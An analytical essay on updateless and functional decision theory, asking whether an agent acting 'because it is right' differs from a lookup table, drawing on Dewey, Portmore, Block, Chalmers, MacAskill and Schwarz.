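
1. An algorithm that cares only whether a decision is right can take input from only one source, an internal list of which decisions to take.
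2. Nothing the algorithm observes changes that list.
3. So an algorithm that cares only about doing right is updateless.

According to the commenter, Kant thought we could work out how to act in every conceivable situation from what it means to be human, whatever our technology or population. John Stuart Mill cared about how things turn out, and refused to predict which acts would do good. On this account, an algorithm described as "concerned only with doing right" might be Kant's but can't be Mill's.

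Nesov answered that the right thing for an increment algorithm to do is to output its parameter plus one, which is 5 if the parameter is 4 and 18 if it is 17. This standard never changes, but the algorithm has to read the parameter, which comes from outside, to meet it. A fixed standard of rightness can therefore make the right act depend on what the agent observes.

The participant who objected that an internal list would turn UDT into a giant lookup table also explained that Nesov's example showed we can just as easily read an algorithm that isn't updateless as doing something because it is right.

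The list doesn't fit UDT very well either. A UDT agent couldn't play Dai's urn game from a list of decisions with no observations attached, because it states a probability of 4/9 for red after drawing one red ball and 5/9 after drawing one white ball. If the list pairs each decision with an observation, it is a lookup table, and it could hold an updating agent's decisions just as well. For example, a row could contain either "On tails, keep the $100" or "On tails, hand over the $100".

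The contrast between Kant and Mill fails for a similar reason, because Mill had a fixed standard too. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he held that acts are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness. Which acts meet that standard depends on the facts, but someone could still care only about meeting it. Mill also approved of working things out in advance. He noted that sailors take the Nautical Almanac to sea with its calculations already done, and thought that people likewise go through life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong. The almanac is a lookup table, and Mill saw no conflict between using one and judging acts by their effects.

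### A standard for any program

Nesov's reply works for far more than adding one. Take any deterministic program *A*, and write *A(x)* for its output on input *x*. Now define an act-evaluating function:

*R(x, a)* = 1 if *a* = *A(x)*, and 0 otherwise.

*R* stays the same whatever the program observes. On every input, it gives 1 to the program's own output and 0 to every other act, so *A* always maximizes *R*. We can therefore describe *A* as an agent that cares only about whether its present act maximizes *R*, and we could define *R* for a thermostat in the same way. On tails, *R* gives 1 to paying if *A* is an updateless agent and to refusing if *A* is an updating one.

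The construction requires *A* to be deterministic, because a program that tosses a coin may return different acts on the same input. If we count the result of the toss as part of the input, the construction works as before.

*R* is easy to define because its scores depend entirely on what *A* does. You can't find out whether paying scores 1 without finding out whether *A* pays, so *R* can't help the program decide or help an observer predict the decision.

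Daniel Dewey used nearly the same construction in a draft paper about agents that maximize utility. He gave a history a utility of 1 if every act in it was what *A* would have done at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes this utility behaves exactly as *A* does, so any agent can be rewritten as a utility maximizer. Dewey concluded that utility maximizers of this kind have no characteristic behavior, because they include every agent. We can say the same of agents that do what is right by some fixed standard.

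The two functions differ after a mistake. Suppose a fault makes the agent do something on Monday that *A* wouldn't have done. Under *R*, Tuesday's act can still score 1. Under Dewey's function, the history already has a utility of 0, and nothing the agent does later can raise it. From then on, the agent has no reason to prefer one act over another. *R* is closer to McAllister's agent, which cares only about its present act.

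LessWrong readers disagreed about how much Dewey's construction shows. One took it to prove that every computable agent, including human beings, has a utility function. Another called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The rewritten agent finds out what *A* would do, labels that act with a 1, and performs it, so the label plays no part in the choice. The first reader answered that without the label the agent wouldn't be a utility maximizer, and the proof wouldn't work.

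Both points are correct. The construction proves that some utility maximizer behaves like *A*, but it doesn't explain why *A* behaves that way. Likewise, *R* is a counterexample to the claim that only updateless agents fit the rightness reading, but it doesn't show that the reading is a good one for any agent.

The word "utility" can make these constructions look more significant than they are. *Lessons from economics* criticizes economists for using it to mean both a person's good and a representation of her preferences. Dewey's ones and zeros are utility only in the second sense, so an agent that "gets" a 1 for keeping its money need not be better off. McAllister's claim that a UDT agent really gains from paying Omega requires more than such a representation, because the agent must also value acting rightly.

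### An updating agent with a real standard

An updating agent also has a more informative standard than *R*. Write *P(w | x)* for the probability of world *w* after the agent has conditioned on observation *x*, and *U(w, a)* for the utility in that world if the agent does *a*. The agent's act-evaluating function is

*S(x, a)* = Σ *P(w | x)* × *U(w, a)*,

where the sum runs over all the worlds in its prior.

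The builder fixes the prior, the utilities and the formula before the agent observes anything, just as a UDT agent's builder does. After Omega announces tails, *S* ranks refusing above paying, so refusing is right. On the rightness reading, the agent is content to keep its $100 because refusing was the right thing to do. It would be equally content to refuse if refusing cost it money, as long as *S* ranked refusing highest.

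This agent can also calculate with worlds it doesn't believe in. Before it hears a weather forecast, its formula covers both rain and dry weather, though the day will turn out only one way. McAllister's point that considering a possibility doesn't commit the agent to believing it is real applies equally to *S* and the updateless formula.

*S* and the updateless formula are both fixed standards that take the observation as an argument. The observation changes the weights that *S* puts on worlds, but not the weights that the updateless formula puts on them. The commenter confused a fixed standard with fixed weights.

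A builder who expects Omega's game earns $4,950 more on average from a UDT agent than from one that maximizes *S*. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, an agent that maximizes *S* wouldn't pay at the cash machine, so Omega would leave it in the desert. It would die of thirst without having done anything wrong by its own standard. The builder therefore has a strong reason to choose a standard other than *S*, but with either standard the agent acts as it does because the action is right.

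### Dai's objection and McAllister's reply

Dai had already asked McAllister why anyone would want the rightness reading and how it helped us understand UDT specifically, since "any possible agent could be interpreted that way". *R* shows that Dai was right about every deterministic agent, and *S* shows that the reading fits ordinary updating agents without any tricks.

McAllister accepted that the reading could fit other agents, but thought we needed it only for the UDT agent. We can usually explain what an agent does by what it thinks might happen in the actual world and how much it would like each outcome. An updating agent has seen tails and wants money, so it keeps the $100. This method wrongly predicts that a UDT agent will keep the money too. The UDT agent pays, and from the outside it seems to take account of worlds that it should know will never happen. We can explain the payment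 by what the builder thought and wanted, but not by what the agent thinks and wants.

This is a good answer to Dai's question, because a reading that fits every agent can still be worth using where the ordinary one fails. But the case for the reading then depends on how bad the alternatives are, and McAllister was less convincing about those.

He objected to the alternative because it is hard to think of an agent that cares about every possible world as learning anything, since it goes on counting worlds after it learns that they aren't actual. On the rightness reading, he thought, we can say the agent learns which of the once-possible worlds is actual. But on his own intermediate view, the agent learns just as much, and the only difference is that its concerns stay the same.

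Nesov also doubted that beliefs about which world is actual served any purpose, and cited Yudkowsky's slogan that beliefs should "pay rent". McAllister replied that the slogan is about anticipating the future, which such beliefs do help with. This is true in general, since someone who knows the coin landed tails can expect to be $100 poorer after paying. But the updateless formula doesn't use that expectation to choose an act. An updating agent's formula does use its new probabilities, so its algorithm gives us a better reason to say that the agent has learned something. The rightness reading fits both agents, but the beliefs that McAllister wanted to add to it fit the updating agent better.

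Nesov also complained that the reading puts the whole agent into an opaque box and labels it an officially approved way to compute. McAllister replied that there was no box, only a "socket" into which a builder can plug particular worlds and a utility function, along with the UDT formula. Nesov's description is accurate for *R*, which contains the whole program and counts whatever the program outputs as right. It doesn't fit the updateless formula, because someone can work out which act the formula favors without first knowing what the agent does. *S* has the same sockets, so McAllister's defense works for an updating agent too.

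### Rewriting moral theories

Moral philosophers have a similar technique, called consequentializing, for rewriting other theories as forms of consequentialism. Portmore (2007) explains in *Consequentializing moral theories* that you take whatever is relevant to whether an act is right under the original theory, and count it as relevant to how outcomes should be ranked. Under the new theory, people should choose the act with the highest-ranked outcome, and the verdicts are the same as under the old one. For a theory that forbids all lies, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* suggests that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

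The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a consequentialist version of the view that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wants us to keep the Ten Commandments. This version ranks one outcome above another if the agent keeps the commandments in the first but not in the second. Both theories forbid lying, but the original explains this by God's will, and the consequentialist version by the low rank of any outcome in which the agent lies.

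Some verdicts don't fit a ranking that everybody shares. Most people think Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if broken promises are bad, two are worse than one, so under a shared ranking Abe should break his. Consequentializers usually solve this by letting the ranking depend on who is acting. Abe then ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise and the others break theirs above the one in which he alone breaks his, while a bystander may rank them the opposite way. *R* also depends on who is acting, since it scores each program by that program's own outputs.

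Portmore argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be rewritten in this way. Campbell Brown disagreed in *Consequentialize This* (2011), using a stricter definition of consequentialism. He thought it excluded, among others, theories that allow moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. If an agent has a finite number of options and a complete ranking of their outcomes, at least one option ranks highest, and maximizing permits it. Such dilemmas never arise for *R*, because a program that returns an output always does what *R* counts as right.

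Hurley (2013), in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, argues that the plausible theories we can consequentialize can just as readily be "deontologized". Consequentialists rank states of affairs and use the ranking to determine which acts are right. Hurley proposes evaluating acts and the reasons for them instead, so that people ought to do what good reasons decisively support. In this framework, consequentialism becomes one view about which reasons are good. If we can translate in both directions, a theory's consequentialist translation is no evidence that the theory was consequentialist all along.

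Translating a theory into consequentialist form need not imply much, as James Dreier's defense of consequentializing illustrates. According to Hurley, Dreier accepts that it is always permissible to do what is best, and takes this as a reason to put theories into consequentialist form, but he doesn't accept that the goodness of outcomes has to explain why acts are right.

McAllister's readings of a UDT agent are translations of this kind, and we can translate accounts of an updating agent too. We can say that it wants to keep its money, which is the outcome-based reading, or that it wants to do whatever *S* ranks highest, which is the act-based reading.

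*Going Algorithmic* compares consequentializing and deontologizing to procedures that some philosophers of science have used to generate rivals to any scientific theory. One simple procedure replaces a theory with the claim that the theory is false but everything observable happens as if it were true. The rival makes the same predictions, but hardly anyone would adopt it, because it doesn't explain why those predictions come true.

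Theories with the same verdicts can still be serious rivals. The encyclopedia mentions William Paley, who thought that God is good and wants us to maximize happiness. If happiness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, Paley's theory permits the same acts as Bentham's utilitarianism. But someone who accepted Paley's theory and then stopped believing in God would lose their explanation of why those acts are right, while a follower of Bentham who stopped believing in God would still have one. McAllister's readings differ in this more serious way, whereas *R* is more like the rival that a philosopher can generate for any theory.

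Hurley later became more skeptical of consequentializing, arguing in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) that it fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. Either the new theory leaves out some of the original's grounds for judging acts, so their verdicts differ, or it includes everything and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. A similar trade-off applies to programs. *S* is more informative than *R* because a program that is supposed to follow *S* can deviate from it, whereas *R* includes everything done by the program it describes and so always matches it.

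Even if these arguments succeed, they don't refute consequentialism. Cummiskey (2026), reviewing Hurley's 2024 book *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, had expected an argument against consequentialism but found a more modest reply to arguments for it. Nesov's increment example is similarly modest. It removes the commenter's reason for thinking that the rightness reading applies only to UDT, but a UDT agent might still be acting because the action is right.

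### What would make one reading better

One requirement is that the agent can get things wrong. Suppose *A* describes everything a machine does, including its faults. If the machine miscalculates and pays Omega when it should have refused, *R* gives the payment a score of 1. By this standard the machine can't do anything wrong, so saying that it does right means very little. We could instead let *A* describe what the builder intended the machine to do. The machine could then make mistakes, but we could recognize them only if we knew the builder's intentions. *S* avoids this difficulty, since anyone who knows the formula, the prior and the utilities can check the machine's arithmetic.

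The reading must also help us predict what the agent does. Dennett used the intentional stance to predict that a thing will do what makes sense given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. In *True Believers* (1981), he considered treating a lectern as believing it is at the center of the civilized world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we already knew that. Under *R*, we interpret every program in the same way, so *R* doesn't help us predict what any of them will do.

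In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett connected prediction with compression. In his example, sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if it is sent dot by dot. If the dots form regular stripes except where noise has changed 1% of them, the sender can describe the stripes and then list the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to locate each exception, so the list takes 90 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it.

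We can do the same with an agent's choices. Suppose Omega always tosses a fair coin but varies the sums. On tails it asks for *L* dollars, and on heads it gives *G* dollars to an agent that would have paid on tails. Each sum can be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, so the agent may face a million different requests, and a table of its answers takes a million bits. If the agent is updateless and refuses when the sums are equal, one rule replaces the whole table: pay if *G* is greater than *L*. *R*, by contrast, is as long as the table if we write it out in full. If we write it as "whatever the program does", we still have to run the program to find each answer.

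An updating agent refuses all million requests. "Maximize *S*" predicts this, but so does the even shorter rule "never hand over money". To choose between them, we need to vary the game further. Suppose Omega will immediately give *K* dollars to anyone who pays on tails. Paying then scores *K* − *L* by *S*, so an agent that follows *S* pays if *K* is greater than *L*. An agent that never hands over money still refuses. If we watched only the original game, we might pick the wrong standard.

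Sometimes a rule describes an agent better than any account of what the agent wants to bring about. One example is the agent that always takes the first option it hears. In Newcomb's Problem, an observer who thinks this agent wants money should predict the same choice whichever option comes first, and will be wrong half the time if both orders are equally common. The observer could save the theory by counting the order of the options as part of the outcome, much as a consequentializer counts a broken promise, but then the agent's supposed preferences just restate the rule. This agent isn't updateless in any interesting sense, yet "it does what is right according to its rule" describes it better than "it wants money".

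These tests can show that one standard describes an agent better than another, but they are much less useful for choosing between motives. McAllister's three readings of a UDT agent all use the same formula, so they make the same predictions and compress its choices equally well. The same is true of an updating agent, whether we say it wants money or wants to act rightly by *S*. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of somebody's beliefs might do about equally well, with no deeper fact to show which was correct. This is compatible with McAllister's defense of his reading, which was that it might be more natural for us.

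A reading can also help a builder who wants to change the agent. Suppose Omega starts asking for chocolate instead of dollars. *R* has no score for a request that the old program couldn't receive. *S* and the updateless formula can both score it once the builder decides what chocolate is worth and what Omega's offer implies.

Suppose the builder of a UDT agent discovers that Omega's coin lands heads only once in 200 tosses, and the agent has no way to find this out. A builder who thinks of the agent's 0.5 as a record of their own beliefs about the coin will replace it with 0.005, and the agent will stop paying. But if the 0.5 is just part of what rightness is for the agent, then nothing needs correcting by the agent's standard. McAllister avoided this problem by giving the builder separate reasons for choosing the function. The builder can decide when to revise the function based on those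 reasons rather than on the agent's devotion to it.

The builder might instead decide that the agent should stop giving weight to worlds it has ruled out. Someone who reads the agent as caring about every world would say that the builder needs to change what the agent cares about, while McAllister would say that the agent's standard of rightness needs to change. Both would make the same edit to the code, replacing *P(w)* with *P(w | x)*.

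## When do two processes run the same algorithm?

A machine that contains only the finished table has no *P(w)* to replace, so nobody could make that edit to it. To make it stop paying Omega, a builder would have to rewrite the tails row itself. This machine and the full updateless agent give identical outputs until one of them is edited. Whether UDT is a lookup table depends partly on whether we count them as one agent or two.

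### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two things can give the same answers to every question even though only one is intelligent. He was criticizing a view based on the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person can't tell which is which. Block thought the test relied too much on the judge, since even a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist had fooled people in short conversations. He therefore considered an improved version of the view, on which a thing is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anybody might say.

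His counterexample is a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. People could type only finitely many conversations in that time. A very large team of programmers records every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the recordings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the recordings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

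The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared it to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move into the second game, waits for the reply, and copies that back into the first. He seems to play brilliantly because the grandmasters think of all his moves.

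Programmers would also design a truly intelligent machine, but Block didn't think its intelligence would therefore belong to them. They would presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems, instead of the replies. He allowed that Martians could process information very differently from us and still be intelligent. He claimed only that some ways of producing sensible replies are too simple to count as intelligent.

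Block considered the objection that nobody could build his machine. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article replying to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. Even if this is right about conversation, behavior can't distinguish the two machines in Omega's game, because the finished table behaves exactly as the full agent does. Anyone who thinks the machines differ has to identify an internal difference, as Block did.

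### Where the table came from

Yudkowsky asked a different question about lookup tables in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). GAZP stands for the "generalized anti-zombie principle", where a zombie is a being that behaves like a person but has no consciousness. A philosopher might propose a zombie whose skull contains a giant lookup table (GLUT) with all the inputs and outputs of a human brain. Yudkowsky responded that we should "follow the improbability" and ask what produced the table, since it is extremely unlikely to exist by chance. If somebody filled it in by running a detailed simulation of a brain on every input, we should look for the consciousness in those simulations.

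This argument gets stronger as the table gets bigger. The mugging has one important row, the one for tails, and someone who fills it in by tossing a coin has one chance in two of matching a UDT agent. A machine that pays Omega could therefore easily have got that row by luck. With 20 such rows, the chance of matching them all is about one in a million, and with 1,024 it is negligible. If all 1,024 rows match, we can be confident that something like the agent's calculation produced them.

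Block cared less about origins. In a footnote, he imagined his machine arising by cosmic accident and thought it would be just as unintelligent, since it would still only search its recordings.

The two approaches give different answers about a UDT agent that found its best policy yesterday and stored it in a table. Judged by where the table came from, the agent is passing on its own work, unlike Jones, because it wrote the table by comparing policies. But if we ask how it produces today's answer, it looks up a row. It still differs from a machine that contains only the table, because it can recalculate if Omega changes the payoffs. If it erased everything except the table to save space, it would become that simpler machine by Block's standard, even though it wrote every row itself.

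### A prisoner's dilemma against a table

A table's origin can also matter to someone else making a decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm, combined with particular beliefs and utilities. When an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) supposes that its algorithm has a different output, it assumes that every other instance of the algorithm would have that output too.

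Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the prison terms for a similar case. Each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other.

Confessing takes at least a year off an agent's prison sentence whatever the other prisoner does, so causal decision theory, which counts only what an act would cause, recommends it. An FDT agent that faces its twin stays silent, because if its algorithm output "confess", the twin would confess too.

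Now replace the twin with a machine that stores one row for this game. The machine does no reasoning and serves no sentence, but its entry counts as the other prisoner's choice. The agent doesn't know what the entry is. It does know how the builder chose it, and there are three possibilities:

| How the builder filled in the row | Agent stays silent | Agent confesses | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
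| Ran the agent's procedure on this game and copied the answer | 1 year | 5 years | Silence |
| Ran the procedure and wrote down the opposite | 10 years | 0 years | Confessing |
| Tossed a fair coin | 5.5 years on average | 2.5 years on average | Confessing |

Causal decision theory recommends confessing in every case, since the entry is already there when the agent decides. FDT agrees about the last two cases. In the first, it treats the table like a twin, because the entry would have been different if the agent's procedure had given a different answer.

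The coin might still give the table the same entry as the agent's answer, but an FDT agent confesses because nothing about its procedure affects how the coin lands. Silence seems better if we look only at the cases where the two match, since silent agents then serve one year and confessing agents serve five. Those cases leave out the silent agents who met "confess" and got ten years, and the confessing agents who met "silent" and went free.

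An entry can also depend on the procedure to some extent. Suppose the builder copies the procedure's answer with probability *r*, and otherwise tosses the coin. The expected sentences are then:

Silence: *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 5.5 years

Confessing: *r* × 5 + (1 − *r*) × 2.5 years

Silence is better if *r* is greater than 3/7, or about 43%.

FDT's name is slightly misleading here, because a table that matches the agent on every input by accident computes the same function as the agent. Levinstein and Soares write that all instances of a function vary together when the agent considers a different output. Taken literally, this would include the accidental table, so the agent would stay silent. To give the intended recommendation, FDT needs the narrower condition that the other machine's output depends on what the agent's procedure yields.

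This dependence can arise without copying. Two companies can build calculators without knowing about each other, and both calculators will show 12 for 7 + 5 because both add. Similarly, if two engineers separately write the same decision procedure, FDT would have each of their agents stay silent against the other. Levinstein and Soares also want to include a twin that runs only a "close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. They acknowledge that a full theory needs an account of similarity between algorithms, and leave that account for future work.

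This kind of dependence doesn't require intelligence. A table with a copied entry has the intelligence of a toaster by Block's standard, yet an FDT agent treats it like a twin. Block also described a computer that predicts what you will do by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He suspected that it wouldn't be intelligent either, but didn't have space to argue this fully. An FDT agent should still take the computer's predictions seriously, because they depend on how the agent decides.

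Some defenders of FDT argue that an agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or a predictor's simulation of it. An agent that is reasoning can rule out being the one-row table, but it could be the earlier run that the builder used to fill in the row. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) replies that we can stipulate that a simulated algorithm isn't conscious, so a conscious person knows they aren't a simulation. Even if that is right, FDT recommends silence against a copied entry, because the recommendation depends on how the procedure's answer determined the entry, not on the agent's uncertainty about which run it is.

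### MacAskill's calculators

So far there has been a fact about which procedure the builder ran. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill says that such facts depend on how we interpret a machine's inputs and outputs. He imagines two calculators that are identical except for a minus sign. The second, from a foreign country, shows −12 when the first shows 12, and 12 when the first shows −12.

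If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. But perhaps people in the foreign country write negative numbers without a sign and positive numbers with one. In that case the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no deeper fact about whether they run the same algorithm. If he is right, FDT's advice to an agent facing a predictor depends on whether we interpret the predictor as running the agent's algorithm, and that choice of interpretation is arbitrary.

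One commenter replied that the calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other. According to the commenter, this is all FDT needs. If your simulation speaks French, it outputs "une boîte" when you output "one box", and you can still work out what follows from each pair of outputs. You and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but none of that affects how much money you get.

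The second row of the prisoner's dilemma table supports this reply. We could describe the machine's procedure as the agent's followed by a reversal, or as the agent's own procedure in a notation where "silent" means "confess". Either way, the agent gets ten years if it stays silent and goes free if it confesses, because the prison counts a particular mark as a confession however we interpret it. So the agent doesn't have to settle whether the two procedures are "the same" as long as it knows how the machine's physical output depends on its own.

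MacAskill anticipated part of this. He thought the same problem would affect any account of when one process's output depends on another's in the way FDT requires. He worried more that most accounts of physical computation allow many ways of matching a machine's physical states to an algorithm's states, so a single process can run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then supposing a different output would also mean supposing a different economy. The agent would have to consider that difference when choosing between boxes, though it seems irrelevant.

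Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, agreed in the comments that a satisfactory account shouldn't have this consequence, and that finding one is a big challenge for FDT. But he didn't think the difficulty was unique to FDT. He believes that an organism's suffering depends on the computations taking place in it, and if so, we need facts about which computations a physical system carries out, whatever we think of FDT. He also noted that Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective degrees of belief, and suggested that an agent's view of what depends on its algorithm might be subjective too, though he admitted that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

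MacAskill also thought FDT's advice would change too abruptly. He imagined a physical process that merely influences both the agent and the other prisoner, and that slowly becomes more complicated until it is a predictor that reasons about the agent. At some point, a tiny change will switch FDT's recommendation from confessing to silence. Several readers answered that good decisions often switch like this, as when a traveler moves from one hotel to another because the first has become slightly more expensive.

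In the hotel case, however, the prices change gradually and only the choice jumps. If a process either is or isn't an instance of the agent's algorithm, the expected sentence for silence can also jump, from 5.5 years to one. The readers' answer works better if dependence comes in degrees, as with the builder who copies the answer with probability *r*. The expected sentences then change gradually, and the agent switches at 3/7 because they are equal there.

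### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Philosophers of mind had already argued about whether physical things run particular algorithms. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose an automaton without inputs alternates between states A and B every minute. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states in the first, third and fifth minutes A and the others B. With these labels, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order.

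John Searle made a similar claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall had the same structure as the program.

Inputs and outputs restrict which labels we can use. A rock doesn't hand over $100 when Omega asks, so it can't be a UDT agent. But Putnam thought that anything with the right inputs and outputs would then count as implementing the automaton. On that view, the critic is right that a machine with only the finished table runs the same algorithm as a full UDT agent.

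David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation has to support the right counterfactuals. A system must go through the right states, and it must be true that it would also have done so if it had started in a different state or received a different input. Putnam's labels don't establish what the rock would have done in those cases.

Chalmers found this condition still too weak, since a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for simple automata. He therefore required the physical system to match the algorithm's internal structure. An algorithm's state usually has several parts, such as the numbers it has stored. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the algorithm specifies.

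By this standard, the two children who add 7 and 5 run different algorithms. The child who counts on from seven passes through 8, 9, 10 and 11 before reaching 12. If something makes her skip from 9 to 11 and she still takes five steps, she ends at 13. The child who remembers the table of sums keeps no running count, so her answer can't be changed in this way.

The same test separates the full UDT agent from the finished table. Part of the agent stores the size of Omega's prize. If someone changes it from $10,000 to $50, the expected value of paying becomes 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25, and the agent refuses. The table has no part that stores the prize, so the only way to make it refuse is to change the row. If the agent is relying on a policy it stored yesterday, changing the prize today has no effect until it calculates again. An agent that pays from memory is therefore running the table's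 algorithm, even if it used UDT's algorithm to calculate the policy yesterday.

So the critic who counts one agent and the defender who counts two can both be right, if the critic is counting functions and the defender is counting algorithms. Chalmers's condition makes counting algorithms much less arbitrary than MacAskill suggests, but that doesn't mean we should always count that way. For an agent in the prisoner's dilemma, a table with a copied entry matters in the same way as a twin, even though it doesn't run the agent's algorithm.

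Chalmers's condition also limits when the US economy counts as running an agent's algorithm. A system can still run several algorithms at once, since a computer that runs UDT also runs the multiplication UDT uses. But a clever labeling of the economy's past isn't enough to make it run the agent's algorithm. Its parts would have to affect one another as the parts of the agent's calculation do, including in circumstances that never arise, and it would have to receive a matching input. For an algorithm of any complexity, this would be an enormous coincidence. It is still possible in principle, and an agent following FDT would then have to take the economy into account.

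### Supposing that you are a different kind of agent

Even an FDT agent that knows exactly which machines run its algorithm has to suppose a mathematical falsehood about its output. It therefore needs a theory of such impossible suppositions, or counterpossibles. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that both pairs of writers who introduced FDT admit they don't have a complete theory.

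Schwarz explains why ordinary mathematical reasoning doesn't help. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, and derive a contradiction from it. Anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent supposes in this way that its algorithm outputs "confess", it can derive that the table contains "confess", that it contains "silent", and that the prison is a round square.

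Schwarz also asks what happens to the algorithm's other outputs. Suppose FDT recommends staying silent in one game and paying in another. If the agent imagines that FDT recommends confessing in the first game, can it assume that FDT still recommends paying in the second? If not, the agent might choose an act in one game because of what would follow in a completely different one.

The effect of changing one output is easier to work out for a lookup table than for a calculation. A builder can change one row of a table and leave the others alone, but changing a calculation so that it gives 13 for 7 + 5 may also change its answers to many other sums. UDT1.1 avoids having to work out how one output affects the others by comparing whole policies, though it still has to work out what else in the world would be different under each policy.

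Schwarz's alternative, in which the agent supposes that it is the kind of agent who chooses A, works well for the one-row table. If the agent were the kind that confesses, a builder who copied its answer would have written "confess", while a builder who tossed a coin would have written the result of the toss. The agent therefore stays silent if the builder copied its answer and confesses if the builder tossed a coin, without deciding what counts as the same algorithm.

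The two suppositions give different results when two engineers have independently written the same procedure for their agents. FDT supposes that your algorithm had a different output, in which case the other agent's output would differ too. Schwarz instead supposes that you were a different kind of agent, and the other engineer might still have built the same agent if you were. An FDT agent would then have a reason to stay silent, but an agent using Schwarz's supposition would not.

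Sometimes it seems better that the supposition doesn't reach so far. In a case that Schwarz calls Procreation, you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You think your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells you to have children. If you suppose only that you are the kind of person who doesn't have them, your father's decision can stay as it was, and you can avoid the misery. (Schwarz isn't proposing this as his own theory. He thinks that a selfish prisoner should confess even against a twin.)

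### The algorithm and the motive

Some differences in what agents care about are differences in their algorithms. Schwarz points out that a builder can make twins cooperate without FDT by making each care about the other's sentence as much as its own. If one twin stays silent, the two serve two years in total when the other is also silent and ten when it confesses. If one confesses, they serve ten whatever the other does. Silence is never worse, so an agent that follows causal decision theory can choose it.

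Against a real twin, this caring agent and a selfish FDT agent both stay silent, but they can act differently against the one-row table. No one serves the table's prison term, so the caring agent considers only its own and confesses. The FDT agent stays silent if the builder copied the agent's answer into the table. The difference is also visible in their code, where the caring agent adds the two prison terms together and the FDT agent doesn't.

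McAllister's readings of a UDT agent are different, because they all leave its code the same. Changing the stored prize to $50 makes the agent refuse under every reading. We could use Chalmers's condition to show that a machine runs the updateless formula instead of looking up a row, but we couldn't use it to show which reading is correct.

MacAskill's objection also concerns the algorithm, not the motive. If he is right that no fact settles which algorithm a machine runs, FDT's advice is unclear in the cases where that matters. Its advice stays the same if only the motive is unsettled. For example, an FDT agent facing a twin in the prisoner's dilemma can predict that the twin's answer will match its own without knowing whether the twin wants a shorter sentence or only wants to do what its formula ranks highest.

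## Can an agent be updateless without the whole table?

An agent that calculates its tails row when Omega asks for the money is updateless without having a finished table. But Nesov's story gives the agent the odds, the payoffs and Omega's accuracy, which are all it needs for that calculation. An agent that has to work these out learns something by doing so. It can be updateless without the whole table only if it can use the results without having a row for each one it might reach.

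### Observations without a row

In the umbrella example, an agent could write its table before hearing the forecast and do just as well as one that waited. But it can't pick the best table unless it already knows how much each action is worth after each forecast.

UDT1.01, an algorithm proposed on the Alignment Forum, is an attempt to deal with this. It defines "observation" broadly, as any data that can affect what the agent does. An observation is planned if the agent's policy has a row for it, and unplanned otherwise. The coin in Omega's game is a planned observation. Unplanned observations include the results of the calculations the agent uses to choose its policy, such as the expected utility of paying or its best guess about its own future behavior.

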